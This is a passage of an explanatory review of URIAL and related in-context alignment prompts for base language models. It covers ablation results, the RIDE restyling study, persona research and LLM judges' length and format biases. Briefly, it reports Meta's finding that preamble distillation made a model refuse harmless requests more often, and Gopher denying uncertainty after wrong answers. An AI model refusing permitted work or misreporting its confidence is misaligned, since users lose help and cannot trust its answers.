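### Later versions of the prompt

URIAL now refers to several prompts. AI2 lists the files for the 2023 experiments, including one with only the preamble, but recommends two later versions, which it labels "no refusal" and "safer". Each has three exemplars and about 1,000 tokens.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, print a URIAL prompt that fits the "no refusal" label, though they do not name the file. Its preamble lists tasks the assistant excels at, such as reasoning, creative writing and coding, and calls for comprehensive answers, but has no rules about harmful content. A grade-school math problem and a question about how to deep-fry a turkey replace the torture and detective exemplars.

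This version is closer to the usual description of URIAL than the 2023 prompt. All three answers now begin by agreeing to help, with phrases such as "Hello! Certainly!" and "Hi, I'm happy to help you." All three use numbered lists, although the steps in the math answer have no headings. The renewable-energy answer now gives a definition before the list.

The prompt does contain some safety language, as the turkey answer ends with a reminder to watch the fryer and keep a fire extinguisher nearby. That is useful advice about a real fire risk, whereas the 2023 prompt included an answer reminding a user who had asked about torture that violence is not a solution. A URIAL score from a later study may therefore come from a prompt with quite different safety content, so it is not always comparable with the 2023 scores.

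### Why the results do not isolate style

When Lin and colleagues replaced plain exemplars with URIAL, they changed at least five things at once: the preamble, the tone, the structure, the length and the content. Let *S* be the average score, and write 0 for the plain version of each feature and 1 for URIAL's version. For Llama-2-7B, the experiment measured

$$S(1,1,1,1,1) - S(0,0,0,0,0) = 4.33 - 3.18 = 1.15$$

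Five features with two versions each make $2^5 = 32$ possible prompts, and this comparison covers two of them. To find the effect of a warm tone, for example, one could add greetings to the plain answers or remove them from URIAL's, changing nothing else. These tests might give different results, because a greeting could matter more when the rest of the answer is curt. Some features are also hard to separate even in principle, because adding explanations to a list makes it longer.

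The separate scores for each aspect don't show which part of the prompt caused each gain, because several parts could have. Engagement rose from 3.23 to 4.65, which could be due to the greetings and friendly endings or to the preamble's line about an engaging tone. Depth rose from 2.67 to 3.88, perhaps because the example answers were detailed or because the preamble called for detail. Safety rose from 1.97 to 4.29, which could be due to the preamble's rules, the refusal or the closing disclaimers.

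In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism, that URIAL lacked a quantitative analysis of each style factor, and they test several features one at a time. The 2023 experiments show that the full URIAL prompt worked on the models of the time, but not whether a shorter prompt, without the greetings or the disclaimers, would have worked as well.

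## The preamble that describes the assistant

A preamble identifies the next speaker for a base model. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, illustrates this with the question "Who are you?" Given only the question, the base model Llama-2-7B output a self-description by a woman in her twenties. When the researchers put the question between markers for a user's turn and an assistant's turn, the model answered that it was the user's assistant. They then added a one-line preamble, and the model repeated it almost word for word: "I am a helpful, respectful and honest assistant."

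Each version of the prompt held more information about the speaker. One can write this as a sum over possible speakers *s*, where *c* is the preamble, *q* the question and *a* the answer:

$$p(a \mid c, q) = \sum_s p(s \mid c, q)\; p(a \mid s, c, q)$$

The first factor is the probability that a given speaker is talking, and the second is the probability that this speaker would give that answer. This sum is a useful way to think about prompts, though a base model doesn't literally calculate it. A preamble mostly changes the first factor, by making a polite assistant more likely and an anonymous blogger less likely. Examples change it too, by showing some of the speaker's lines, so a description might add little once the prompt contains good examples.

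### From fourteen conversations to one paragraph

The practice is older than URIAL. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a 4,600-word prompt to make Anthropic's base models "helpful, honest, and harmless". The prompt contained a short description of the assistant and fourteen invented conversations in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it quickly, before they had built any tests.

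None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but prompted models often avoided harmful behavior, and the prompt improved their scores on a small harmlessness test. Larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but toxicity tended to fall with size when the prompt was included. Askell and colleagues credit the "personality" that the prompt gave the model. This makes sense if the model is predicting a character, because someone who has been kind and careful in fourteen conversations is unlikely to help with a crime in the next one.

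The prompt made small models worse at programming tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better with it. It also took up a lot of the model's limited context. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. If *C* is the prompt, *X* is other text and $p_0$ is the original model, the training minimizes

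$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

This differs from training on the prompt itself. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will continue with 64, but a model fine-tuned on that list won't open with 64, because it has only learned that such lists are common.

DeepMind used a shorter prompt of about 800 tokens for its base model Gopher, described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). The preamble introduces a knowledgeable assistant that is "respectful, polite and inclusive" and always tells the truth. In the sample conversation that follows, the assistant declines to compare presidents and recommends a doctor for a tingling leg. DeepMind also fine-tuned Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue, and human raters preferred neither version. However, that dialogue consisted of interview-style transcripts filtered from the web, so the tuned version was a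 weaker baseline than later assistants.

The line about truth didn't make Gopher reliable. A preamble can make a model sound knowledgeable, but it can't supply facts the model lacks. The prompted model named the wrong winner of the 2021 women's US Open and gave $e^{i\pi}+1$ as 2. It then answered "No" when asked whether it was uncertain about any of its answers.

*Llama 2* (2023) includes the Meta system prompt that URIAL adapted, along with the prompts for Vicuna and MPT, which are only a sentence or two long and don't list forbidden content. Meta also used preambles in safety training, through context distillation. It generated them from adjectives such as "responsible" and "wise", expecting the model to associate these words with good behavior. The method helped most when the original answer was poor. When the answer was already good, the model could overemphasize the preamble and respond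 with generic concerns. It also refused harmless requests more often. Meta therefore used the method only for adversarial requests, and only when a reward model scored the new answer higher.

Gopher's preamble describes the assistant in the third person. Meta's gives orders ("Always answer as helpfully as possible"), which suits a model that has learned to follow instructions. URIAL gives similar orders to base models, which lack that training, and Lin and colleagues called this a relatively unexplored use of system prompts. The orders can still work as a description, since a transcript that opens with rules for an assistant will probably show the assistant following them.

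### The assistant inside a base model

Researchers now often call the described speaker a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A model that can infer these traits can predict text more easily, so pretraining should reward learning to infer them.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this into an account of AI assistants. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model has to represent what each of them wants. It learns to do this for a huge range of people and fictional characters. A prompt can then make an assistant the character most likely to speak, and later training refines that character. Marks and colleagues say that the idea isn't new and that they don't know how complete it is, including whether a trained model has some agency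 apart from the assistant character.

The most direct evidence about base models comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had tuned models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and recorded the models' activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text). The roles differed most along a direction with fantastical characters at one end and roles like reviewer and consultant at the other. The tuned models' normal assistant was near the second end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

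$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model behaves normally, and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles it fully played.

They then added multiples of *v* to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations described therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals more often, and a religious purpose less often. After "I would describe myself as", words like "friendly" and "helpful" became more common. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant persona is based mostly on helpful human characters in the pretraining data, and that later tuning adds features such as being an AI.

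This makes it plausible that the phrase "helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" elicits a kind of character that a base model can already write. But the experiment doesn't test preambles, because Lu and colleagues changed the activations directly and took the axis from tuned models.

The link between human characters and the assistant also seems to persist after tuning. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters who resemble them take on traits of those characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises a related worry that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may inherit values nobody intended. A preamble of a few adjectives leaves a lot for the model to fill in.

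### What happens when each part is missing

Huang and colleagues measured how much the preamble contributes to URIAL. They divided the prompt into three parts (markers, preamble and exemplars) and tested all eight combinations on Llama 2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 ordinary and 100 safety-related requests from just-eval-instruct, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The prompt had the 2023 preamble, but the turkey-frying question replaced the detective one.

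| Markers | Preamble | Exemplars | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| yes | no | no | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| no | yes | no | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| yes | yes | no | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| no | no | yes | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| yes | no | yes | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
| no | yes | yes | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| yes | yes | yes | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

Every setting with exemplars scored higher than every setting without them. Even the worst 7B result with exemplars (4.19) was above the best 70B result without them (3.81).

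Except for the bare question in the first row, the prompts in the "no markers" rows still had plain "Query:" and "Answer:" headings and lacked only the symbols around them. Adding the preamble to a prompt that already has markers is therefore the clearest test of its effect. At 7B, this raised the average score from 2.60 to 3.25. Safety rose most, from 1.47 to 3.19.

The preamble also includes a request for detailed answers, but at 7B it raised depth only from 1.78 to 2.50. Using exemplars instead of the preamble raised depth to 3.80. At 70B, answers averaged 94 words with or without the preamble, compared with 172 with exemplars and no preamble. Showing the model the desired level of detail was evidently much more effective than requesting it.

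With exemplars, the preamble changed the average by between −0.11 and +0.06. The experiment also helps explain URIAL's high safety scores in 2023. At 7B, with markers, the exemplars without the preamble scored 4.75 for safety, and the preamble without the exemplars scored 3.19. The exemplars alone were enough to produce most of the gain, though these results don't separate the effect of the sample refusal from that of the rest of the exemplars.

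Oddly, the 70B model scored only 1.74 in the table with the preamble but no markers or exemplars, lower than with a bare question. Its answers averaged about eight words. In 161 of 200 cases, the model started again from "Query:" instead of answering, and the software cut the output there, leaving an empty answer. GPT-4o gave this setting only 1.55 for safety, although empty answers are harmless. The smaller models worked normally with the same prompt, and so did the 70B model once it had the markers. Perhaps the opening backquotes made it clearer that an answer had to follow. The score reflects a formatting failure and is little evidence of how well the model could have answered.

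### The cost of the rules

The preamble made the smaller models safer but less helpful. With markers and exemplars already in the prompt, adding it raised the 7B model's safety score from 4.75 to 4.97 and lowered its helpfulness score from 4.29 to 4.05. The 13B model's scores changed in the same directions, but by less. At 70B, both scores rose, helpfulness from 4.88 to 4.93 and safety from 4.97 to 5.00.

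Huang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between helpfulness and safety that shrinks as models grow. Excessive caution may not be the whole explanation, because clarity, factuality, depth and engagement also fell in that 7B comparison, while answers lengthened from 188 to 212 words. This looks more like a small model performing worse with a longer prompt, which would fit Askell and colleagues' programming results. The differences are also small for a test with 100 ordinary questions.

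A system prompt can also lower a tuned model's scores. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 5.00 for safety with or without Meta's system prompt, but the prompt lowered its average from 4.58 to 4.34. The prompt made almost no difference to the 70B model. Lin and colleagues had run the tuned models with their recommended system prompts, so they may have underestimated the tuned 7B model's lead over URIAL.

Huang and colleagues also compared URIAL with tuned models on NaturalQuestions, which has factual questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that software can verify.

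| Test | Model size | Base model | URIAL | Tuned | Tuned, with Meta's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 7B | 30.7 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 10.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 70B | 42.2 | 34.3 | 29.4 | 18.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7B | 2.24 | 3.35 | 5.71 | 4.99 |
| MT-Bench | 70B | 3.46 | 5.34 | 6.31 | 5.91 |
| IFEval | 7B | 26.5 | 20.6 | 41.5 | 37.7 |
| IFEval | 70B | 30.9 | 31.1 | 45.5 | 42.4 |

Meta's system prompt lowered the tuned model's score in every row. The poor NaturalQuestions results partly reflect style, because the scoring counts an answer as correct only if the right words appear in the first sentence. A model that begins with a greeting or restates the question can lose the point even if the correct answer follows.

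URIAL did better than the tuned model on NaturalQuestions but much worse at conversation and at following exact instructions. On IFEval, the 7B base model did better without URIAL's prompt than with it. On a test of tool use, URIAL scored lower than the tuned model at 7B but higher at 70B (46.9 to 41.3).

### Replacing the parts

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues kept all three parts but replaced their contents. Replacing URIAL's preamble with Meta's original system prompt changed the average by at most 0.08, and using different markers changed it by at most 0.06. Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL's rules barely affect MT-Bench scores.

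Replacing the example answers had a larger effect. The researchers kept URIAL's three questions and had GPT-4 write new answers. The new answers lowered the average score in every 7B and 13B setting, by up to 0.47 points. At 70B, they raised it in three of four settings, by at most 0.07 points.

For the 13B model, with URIAL's own preamble and markers, the new answers improved helpfulness, clarity, depth and engagement. The average fell mainly because safety dropped from 4.95 to 3.84. At 7B, safety dropped from 4.97 to 3.50.

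Huang and colleagues traced part of this to one sentence in URIAL's answer to the question about torturing a friend: "However, I cannot assist with that request." GPT-4's answer expressed sympathy, argued against revenge and suggested a calm conversation, but never explicitly refused. When the researchers added the sentence to GPT-4's answer, safety scores rose from 3.50 to 3.88 for the 7B model and from 3.84 to 4.36 for the 13B model. The 70B model, which had scored 4.92 without the sentence, barely changed.

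The sentence closed about a quarter of the gap at 7B and almost half at 13B, so something else about GPT-4's answers also mattered. All of these prompts contained the preamble's rules against harmful content, yet the 7B model was less safe with the rules and GPT-4's answers (3.50) than with URIAL's answers and no rules (4.75). Small models seem to need an example of a plain refusal, while a gentler one was enough for the 70B model.

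## Which stylistic features raise the scores

Hua and colleagues tried to separate the effects of tone, structure and length. They had GPT-4o rewrite existing example answers in one style at a time, then measured how much each version helped a base model. They combined the best versions into new prompts called RIDE (Restyled In-context-learning Demonstration Exemplars). Their study is the most direct attempt to find out which features matter, although some of its comparisons separate the features less cleanly than they appear to.

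### Value impact

Hua and colleagues rate an exemplar by its value impact. The base model answers a question *q* twice, once without the exemplar *c* and once with it. GPT-4o then scores both answers on the six aspects of just-eval-instruct. For an aspect *v*, the value impact is the average difference over a set of questions *Q*:

$$\bar\delta_c^{\,v} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[v(o_c) - v(o)\big]$$

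Here *o* is the answer without the exemplar and $o_c$ is the answer with it.

Suppose three answers score 2, 3 and 4 for helpfulness without an exemplar, and 4, 4 and 3 with it. The differences are +2, +1 and −1, so the value impact is their mean, 2/3 or about 0.67. The exemplar raises the average score even though it lowers the score of one answer.

Comparing a restyled exemplar's value impact with the original's shows the effect of the style. A positive value impact alone doesn't show that the style is good, because almost any exemplar helps a base model.

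### Where the features came from

The candidate exemplars came from two datasets. UltraChat has ordinary questions with answers, and SORRY-Bench has harmful requests that a model should refuse. Hua and colleagues tested the candidates one at a time on 50 questions from just-eval-instruct and looked at the best exemplar for each aspect:

- **Helpfulness and clarity:** numbered instructions for making coffee in a French press (0.52 and 0.85)
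- **Factuality:** an answer that can't say how to opt out of one website's cookies but explains the browser settings (1.11)
- **Depth:** a long letter asking a landlord to repair a window (0.60)
- **Engagement:** a list of ten bands that begins with "Sure" and ends with "I hope you find something you like!" (0.48)
- **Safety:** a refusal to write insults about a classmate, with advice to talk to a teacher or counselor (1.95)

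From these, they picked out four features: greater length, a human-like tone, a three-part structure (introduction, list and summary), and refusals that still give useful guidance.

Five exemplars can suggest which stylistic features raise the scores but can't establish it, because they differ in topic as well as style. The coffee instructions, for example, scored 0.59 for depth, almost as high as the landlord letter.

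### One feature at a time

For a better test, Hua and colleagues took the 20 exemplars with the highest value impact from each dataset. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in every style, and the base model then received one version at a time as its only exemplar. These are the average value impacts for the 20 factual exemplars on the 50 questions:

| Version | Helpful | Clear | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Safe | Average |
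|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.19 | −0.56 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Three-part structure | 1.19 | 0.74 | 1.18 | −0.42 | −1.63 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Greater length | 1.60 | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.42 | −1.47 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Human-like tone | 1.24 | 0.43 | 1.25 | −0.57 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| All three | 1.69 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.14 | 1.02 |

Length raised the average score a little and tone raised it more. Structure didn't change the average because its large effects canceled out. It raised helpfulness from 0.26 to 1.19 and clarity from 0.34 to 0.74, but lowered engagement from −0.56 to −1.63 and also reduced depth. Greater length raised helpfulness even more than structure did, but made the answers less engaging.

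The high average for tone depends heavily on the engagement score, which by definition rewards the human-like tone that GPT-4o added. Without engagement, tone drops from first to last among the single features, averaging 0.50 compared with 0.54 for structure and 0.74 for length. The originals average 0.33, and the version with all three features still comes first, at 0.96.

The features also seem to work better together. The combined version raised the overall average by 0.84, while the separate gains add up to only about 0.55. Most of the difference comes from engagement, which fell with structure or length alone but rose by 1.88 when GPT-4o applied all three features. Long lists may be dull only when they lack a friendly tone.

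Hua and colleagues tested five of the eight possible combinations of the three features, leaving out those with exactly two. Their results therefore don't show what happens when one feature is removed from the full style, which somebody who wants to shorten a prompt needs to know. For example, a long answer in a human-like tone might do just as well without the three-part structure.

### What else the rewriting changed

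Hua and colleagues describe restyling in the language of causal inference. If *A* is the alignment score and *S* the style, the effect of changing from style $s_0$ to style $s_1$ is

$$\text{ATE}(s_1, s_0) = E[A \mid do(S = s_1)] - E[A \mid do(S = s_0)]$$

ATE stands for average treatment effect, and $do(S = s)$ means setting the style by rewriting an example instead of picking one that already has it. Rewriting is better than comparing a coffee recipe with a landlord letter because it keeps the question the same. In estimates on Llama-2-7B with five randomly chosen exemplars from each group, the combined style again did best for factual exemplars.

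The formula isolates the effect of style only if the rewriting leaves the content unchanged, but GPT-4o changed the content. One original answer describes the taste of durian, a tropical fruit, in a paragraph of about 100 words. The combined version has about 340 words and adds hints of almond and vanilla, a custard-like texture and a possible metallic aftertaste. It also drops the original's admission that the assistant has no personal experience of the fruit.

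GPT-4o may also have improved the writing itself. For example, the original durian answer has several sentences that start with a lowercase letter, and the new version corrects them. Changes to structure, length and tone are quite different, yet each raised helpfulness by at least 0.93 and factuality by at least 0.41. Part of this gain could come from being rewritten by GPT-4o, whatever the style. Hua and colleagues did not test this with a control in which GPT-4o rewrote the answers without changing their style.

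Two of the three original answers that the paper prints in full are already numbered lists with short headings. Rewriting these in three parts mainly adds an introduction and a summary, so the result for structure only partly reflects the effect of adding lists.

The combined style includes more than its three named features. GPT-4o's instructions for this style included a sample answer about deep-frying a turkey, much like the one in later URIAL prompts. The sample opens with "Hello! I'm happy to help you" and closes with a safety reminder, and GPT-4o could copy both. The finished coffee and durian answers open by offering to help, and the durian answer ends with advice to "keep an open mind".

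### Rewriting refusals

The results for the 20 safety exemplars look very different:

| Version | Safety | Average of all six aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.93 | 0.74 |
| Three-part structure | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Greater length | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Human-like tone | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Refusal with guidance | 2.19 | 0.80 |

Only the refusal style, which consists of a refusal, a reason and then safe advice, raised the safety score. Hua and colleagues recommend the combined style for factual exemplars and the refusal style for safety exemplars.

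The drop is suspiciously large, though. A friendlier tone shouldn't remove almost all of a refusal's effect if the answer still refuses. Perhaps many of the rewritten answers no longer refused clearly. The paper prints only one refusal rewritten in the combined style. That answer does still refuse, and a prompt containing it had a value impact of 1.96 for safety.

It is also unclear what the "original" safety answers were. SORRY-Bench contains requests without answers, and Hua and colleagues say that a language model wrote the answers in the combined and refusal styles. They add that no original exists for comparison, yet their results include one. They first present the refusal about the classmate as a high-scoring candidate, then later print the same answer, word for word, as an example of the refusal style. The rise from 1.93 to 2.19 may therefore be a difference between two sets of similar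 refusals, in which case it is weak evidence about the effect of restyling.

### The finished prompts

Hua and colleagues next searched for good combinations of three exemplars. They started with the exemplars that had the highest average value impact, swapped in other candidates one at a time, and abandoned a line of search after several swaps in a row had lowered the score. They ended up with three prompts, all with URIAL's 2023 preamble:

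- The **factual-only prompt** has answers about coffee, the environmental effects of mining and the taste of durian, all in the combined style.
- The **list-refusal prompt** replaces the durian answer with a refusal to insult the classmate. The refusal continues with eight numbered tips for behaving well online.
- The **short-refusal prompt** refuses the same request in a single paragraph.

The last two prompts differ only in how one answer is written, so they are a cleaner test than the 20 safety exemplars. On the just-eval-instruct questions that Hua and colleagues held back for testing, the short refusal gave better safety scores with all three base models: 4.45 against 4.17 on Llama-2-7B, 4.89 against 4.50 on Mistral-7B, and 2.69 against 2.44 on OLMo-7B. Both answers refuse in their first sentence, so a long list of advice probably makes a refusal less effective as an example.

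The overall averages on the same questions were:

| Base model | URIAL | Factual-only | List-refusal | Short-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.95 | 4.07 | 4.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.50 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 4.60 |
| OLMo-7B | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.48 |

The short-refusal prompt tied with URIAL on Llama, beat it by 0.10 on Mistral and did slightly worse on OLMo. OLMo can read only 2,048 tokens at once, so Hua and colleagues had to delete some list items at random to make their prompts fit. (The paper's abstract attributes the rise from 4.50 to 4.60 to AlpacaEval, but its results tables place it here.)

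A difference of 0.01 is not meaningful on this scale. Replacing all of URIAL's exemplars changed the average by the same amount in Lin and colleagues' test, and Zhao and colleagues saw small fluctuations caused by their GPT-4 judge alone. URIAL scored lower in Hua and colleagues' study than in 2023, by 0.18 on Llama and 0.13 on Mistral. Hua and colleagues used a different judge and slightly fewer questions, and these changes evidently affected the scores more than the choice between URIAL and RIDE did.

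RIDE therefore offers little evidence that its recipe improves on URIAL. But the close scores are interesting because the two prompts have different origins and almost entirely different topics. URIAL's prompt is handwritten, while RIDE's came from GPT-4o and an automatic search. Both have friendly openings, detailed numbered lists and a clear refusal.

The choice of exemplars mattered less than Hua and colleagues suggest. They call ranking by value impact essential because prompts built from ranked exemplars did better than prompts built from randomly drawn ones. But for the short-refusal design, the average value impact was 1.53 with ranked exemplars and 1.43 with random ones, so the random ones gave over 90% of the benefit. Hua and colleagues also restyled the random exemplars and searched for the best combinations in the same way, so these weren't entirely random.

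Restyling itself seems to have had a larger effect. On Llama-2-7B, a prompt with the highest-ranked exemplars in their original form averaged 3.31, and the short-refusal prompt averaged 4.16. The answers were about equally long, at 225 and 238 words. Helpfulness, factuality, depth, engagement and clarity rose by 0.40 to 0.84 points. The prompts also differ in style, and the good results with random exemplars suggest that style accounts for an important part of the gain, though Hua and colleagues credit the search for combinations.

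Safety rose most in that comparison, from 2.55 to 4.45. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which the supposedly original refusals had a value impact of 1.93 for safety. Here, the preamble alone scored 2.24, so two factual exemplars and an original refusal added only 0.31 points. The short-refusal prompt also has two factual exemplars, so they can't fully explain the small gain.

### Longer answers or better ones?

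Hua and colleagues also tested the prompts on AlpacaEval's questions, where GPT-4o again gave scores from 1 to 5. These questions are harmless, and the factual-only prompt did best, probably because a safety exemplar has a small cost on ordinary questions. The paper says that RIDE "enhances response quality without increasing length", but its own figures show longer answers for all three models:

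| Base model | URIAL score | Factual-only score | URIAL words | Factual-only words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.99 | 4.08 | 239 | 264 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.34 | 4.56 | 197 | 277 |
| OLMo-7B | 3.56 | 3.62 | 203 | 209 |

Mistral's score rose the most, and its answers were 41% longer. The model with the smallest gain also had the smallest increase in length. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the Mistral result could partly reflect a judge's bias toward long answers.

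Hua and colleagues point out that the factual-only prompt beat the list-refusal prompt on Llama and Mistral with shorter answers, but the differences in length were under two words, so this is weak evidence for their view. The OLMo results are better evidence. Its answers with the list-refusal and short-refusal prompts were slightly shorter (199 and 192 words) than with URIAL, yet scored slightly higher (3.61 and 3.60). Restyling can apparently bring small gains without extra length, but this doesn't explain the much larger gain on Mistral.

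The scores in the table are averages over every aspect except safety. Hua and colleagues group these aspects under the name "factuality", which is misleading because only one of them measures factual accuracy. On that aspect, the factual-only prompt scored 0.07 higher than URIAL on Mistral, but 0.04 lower on Llama and 0.02 lower on OLMo. Its largest gain on Mistral was 0.48, in depth.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o both wrote the restyled answers and judged the results. A model might well give high scores to answers that imitate its own writing. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may favor text resembling its training data, and they recommend adding human raters.

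One test partly avoids this problem. Hua and colleagues selected MT-Bench questions with definite answers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark each response as right, wrong or uncertain. Replacing URIAL with the factual-only prompt raised the share of right answers from 20% to 27.5% on Llama, from 32.5% to 42.5% on Mistral and from 30% to 35% on OLMo. This is better evidence than a higher depth score because the test assesses whether the answers were correct.

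But the test was small. Judging by the percentages, it probably had about 20 questions with two turns each, so the gains would be three, four and two more right answers out of 40. Hua and colleagues think the list structure helps the models reason, but they tested only the full style, not lists alone, and longer answers might have helped by giving the models more room to work through the problem.

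GPT-4o's scores on the full MT-Bench don't clearly support the reasoning explanation either. Mistral's overall score rose from 6.46 to 6.74, but its math and reasoning scores stayed the same and its coding score fell. The gains came from humanities, science, roleplay and writing. Llama improved in math, from 1.55 to 2.35, and in reasoning, from 3.25 to 3.80, but each category has only ten questions.

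### Openers and disclaimers on their own

Lin, Hua, Huang, Zhao and their colleagues all tested variations on URIAL, but none removed only the opener or only the closing disclaimer. Zhao and colleagues removed whole exemplars or the preamble's rules. Hua and colleagues came closer by testing a human-like tone, but that style affects the entire answer. So we can't tell from these studies how much "Hello!" or a final reminder contributes to the scores.

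*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* comes closest to such a test. It added one sentence of explicit refusal to an exemplar that GPT-4 had written. This raised the average safety score and reduced the number of answers with the lowest possible score. Out of 100 safety-related requests, that number fell from 32 to 23 for Llama-2-7B and from 21 to 11 for the 13B model. The 7B model's answers to these requests also became shorter, from 282 words to 221 on average.

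One sentence in a prompt of about a thousand tokens can thus make a measurable difference. But that sentence showed the model what to do with a harmful request. A greeting could have a much smaller effect because it gives no such instruction.

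## How judges' taste for length and formatting distorts the scores

Most of the evidence for restyling comes from LLM judges, and restyled prompts tend to make a model's answers longer and more formatted. Length bias is a preference for longer answers when the content is no better, and format bias is the same preference for markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. If a judge has either bias, a restyled prompt can score higher without producing better answers.

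### Two answers with the same advice

Suppose somebody asks how to keep cut flowers fresh. One model says in a single sentence to trim the stems, change the water every two days and keep the vase out of the sun. Another gives the same three tips as a bulleted list with a heading and some bold words. The advice is identical, so a fair judge should call it a tie.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five LLM judges pairs like this and measured format bias as

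$$b = P(\text{prefers markdown}) - P(\text{prefers plain prose})$$

A judge has a bias $b$ of 0 if it always calls a tie and 1 if it always picks markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.76. If it compared the two flower models on many such questions, and each tie counted as half a win, the markdown model's win rate would be $(1+b)/2$, or 88%, even though its tips were no better.

Format bias can also hide a real difference in quality. A win rate of 88% corresponds to odds of about 7.3 to 1. Suppose the markdown model's advice is worse, so that it would win only 30% of the time, or odds of 3 to 7, if both models used the same format. If the effects of format and content on the odds multiply, the markdown model's odds are 7.3 × 3/7, or about 3.1 to 1, and it wins 76% of the comparisons despite its worse advice.

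### How strong the biases are

Soumik's judges differed a lot. He measured length bias by pairing 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that were meant to add no new facts. A positive number means the judge favored markdown or the longer answer.

| Judge | Format bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
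| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Format bias was larger than length bias for every judge except Llama. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced format bias, but only to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Soumik also had two people judge 30 of the format pairs. On average they chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the LLM judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human rate. With only 60 human choices, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so people may prefer markdown slightly or not at all. The four judges' rates are still above the upper limit of the human range, about 70%.

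These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones seem to treat length differently. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 500 math and science questions. Each question had two correct answers, one clearer than the other. When the researchers padded the clearer answer, all five judges became less likely to choose it. For each judge, the padding changed more than 5% of verdicts, not counting changes that also occurred when the researchers sent the same prompt twice. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, had rewarded padding.

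The judges were told to ignore length, so by that standard their reaction was still a bias, but it was the opposite of the one that would favor restyled prompts. The result only concerns padding, and these judges might still reward a longer answer that adds details. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test markdown, so format bias may be as strong as before.

People can have length bias too. In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people and three LLM judges compare spoken responses from dialogue systems. People chose the longer response more often than the shorter one, by a margin of 12.9 percentage points. The margin was 17.3 points for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

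Du and colleagues conclude that LLM judges systematically overvalue verbosity. Their figures only partly support this, because Gemini's preference for length was weaker than people's, and the confidence intervals for people and Qwen-Omni-Turbo overlap. The responses also differed in content, so the longer one may sometimes have been better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a strong length bias in Soumik's text comparisons and a weak one in Du and colleagues' study, which suggests that a bias measured on one task may not appear on another.

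### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

One way to correct for length bias is to estimate its effect and subtract it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. It estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

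They first showed that they could easily manipulate the raw win rate with one sentence in the prompt. The reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when they told it to answer with as much detail as possible.

Dubois and colleagues then modeled the probability that the judge prefers model *m* to the reference model *b* on question *x*:

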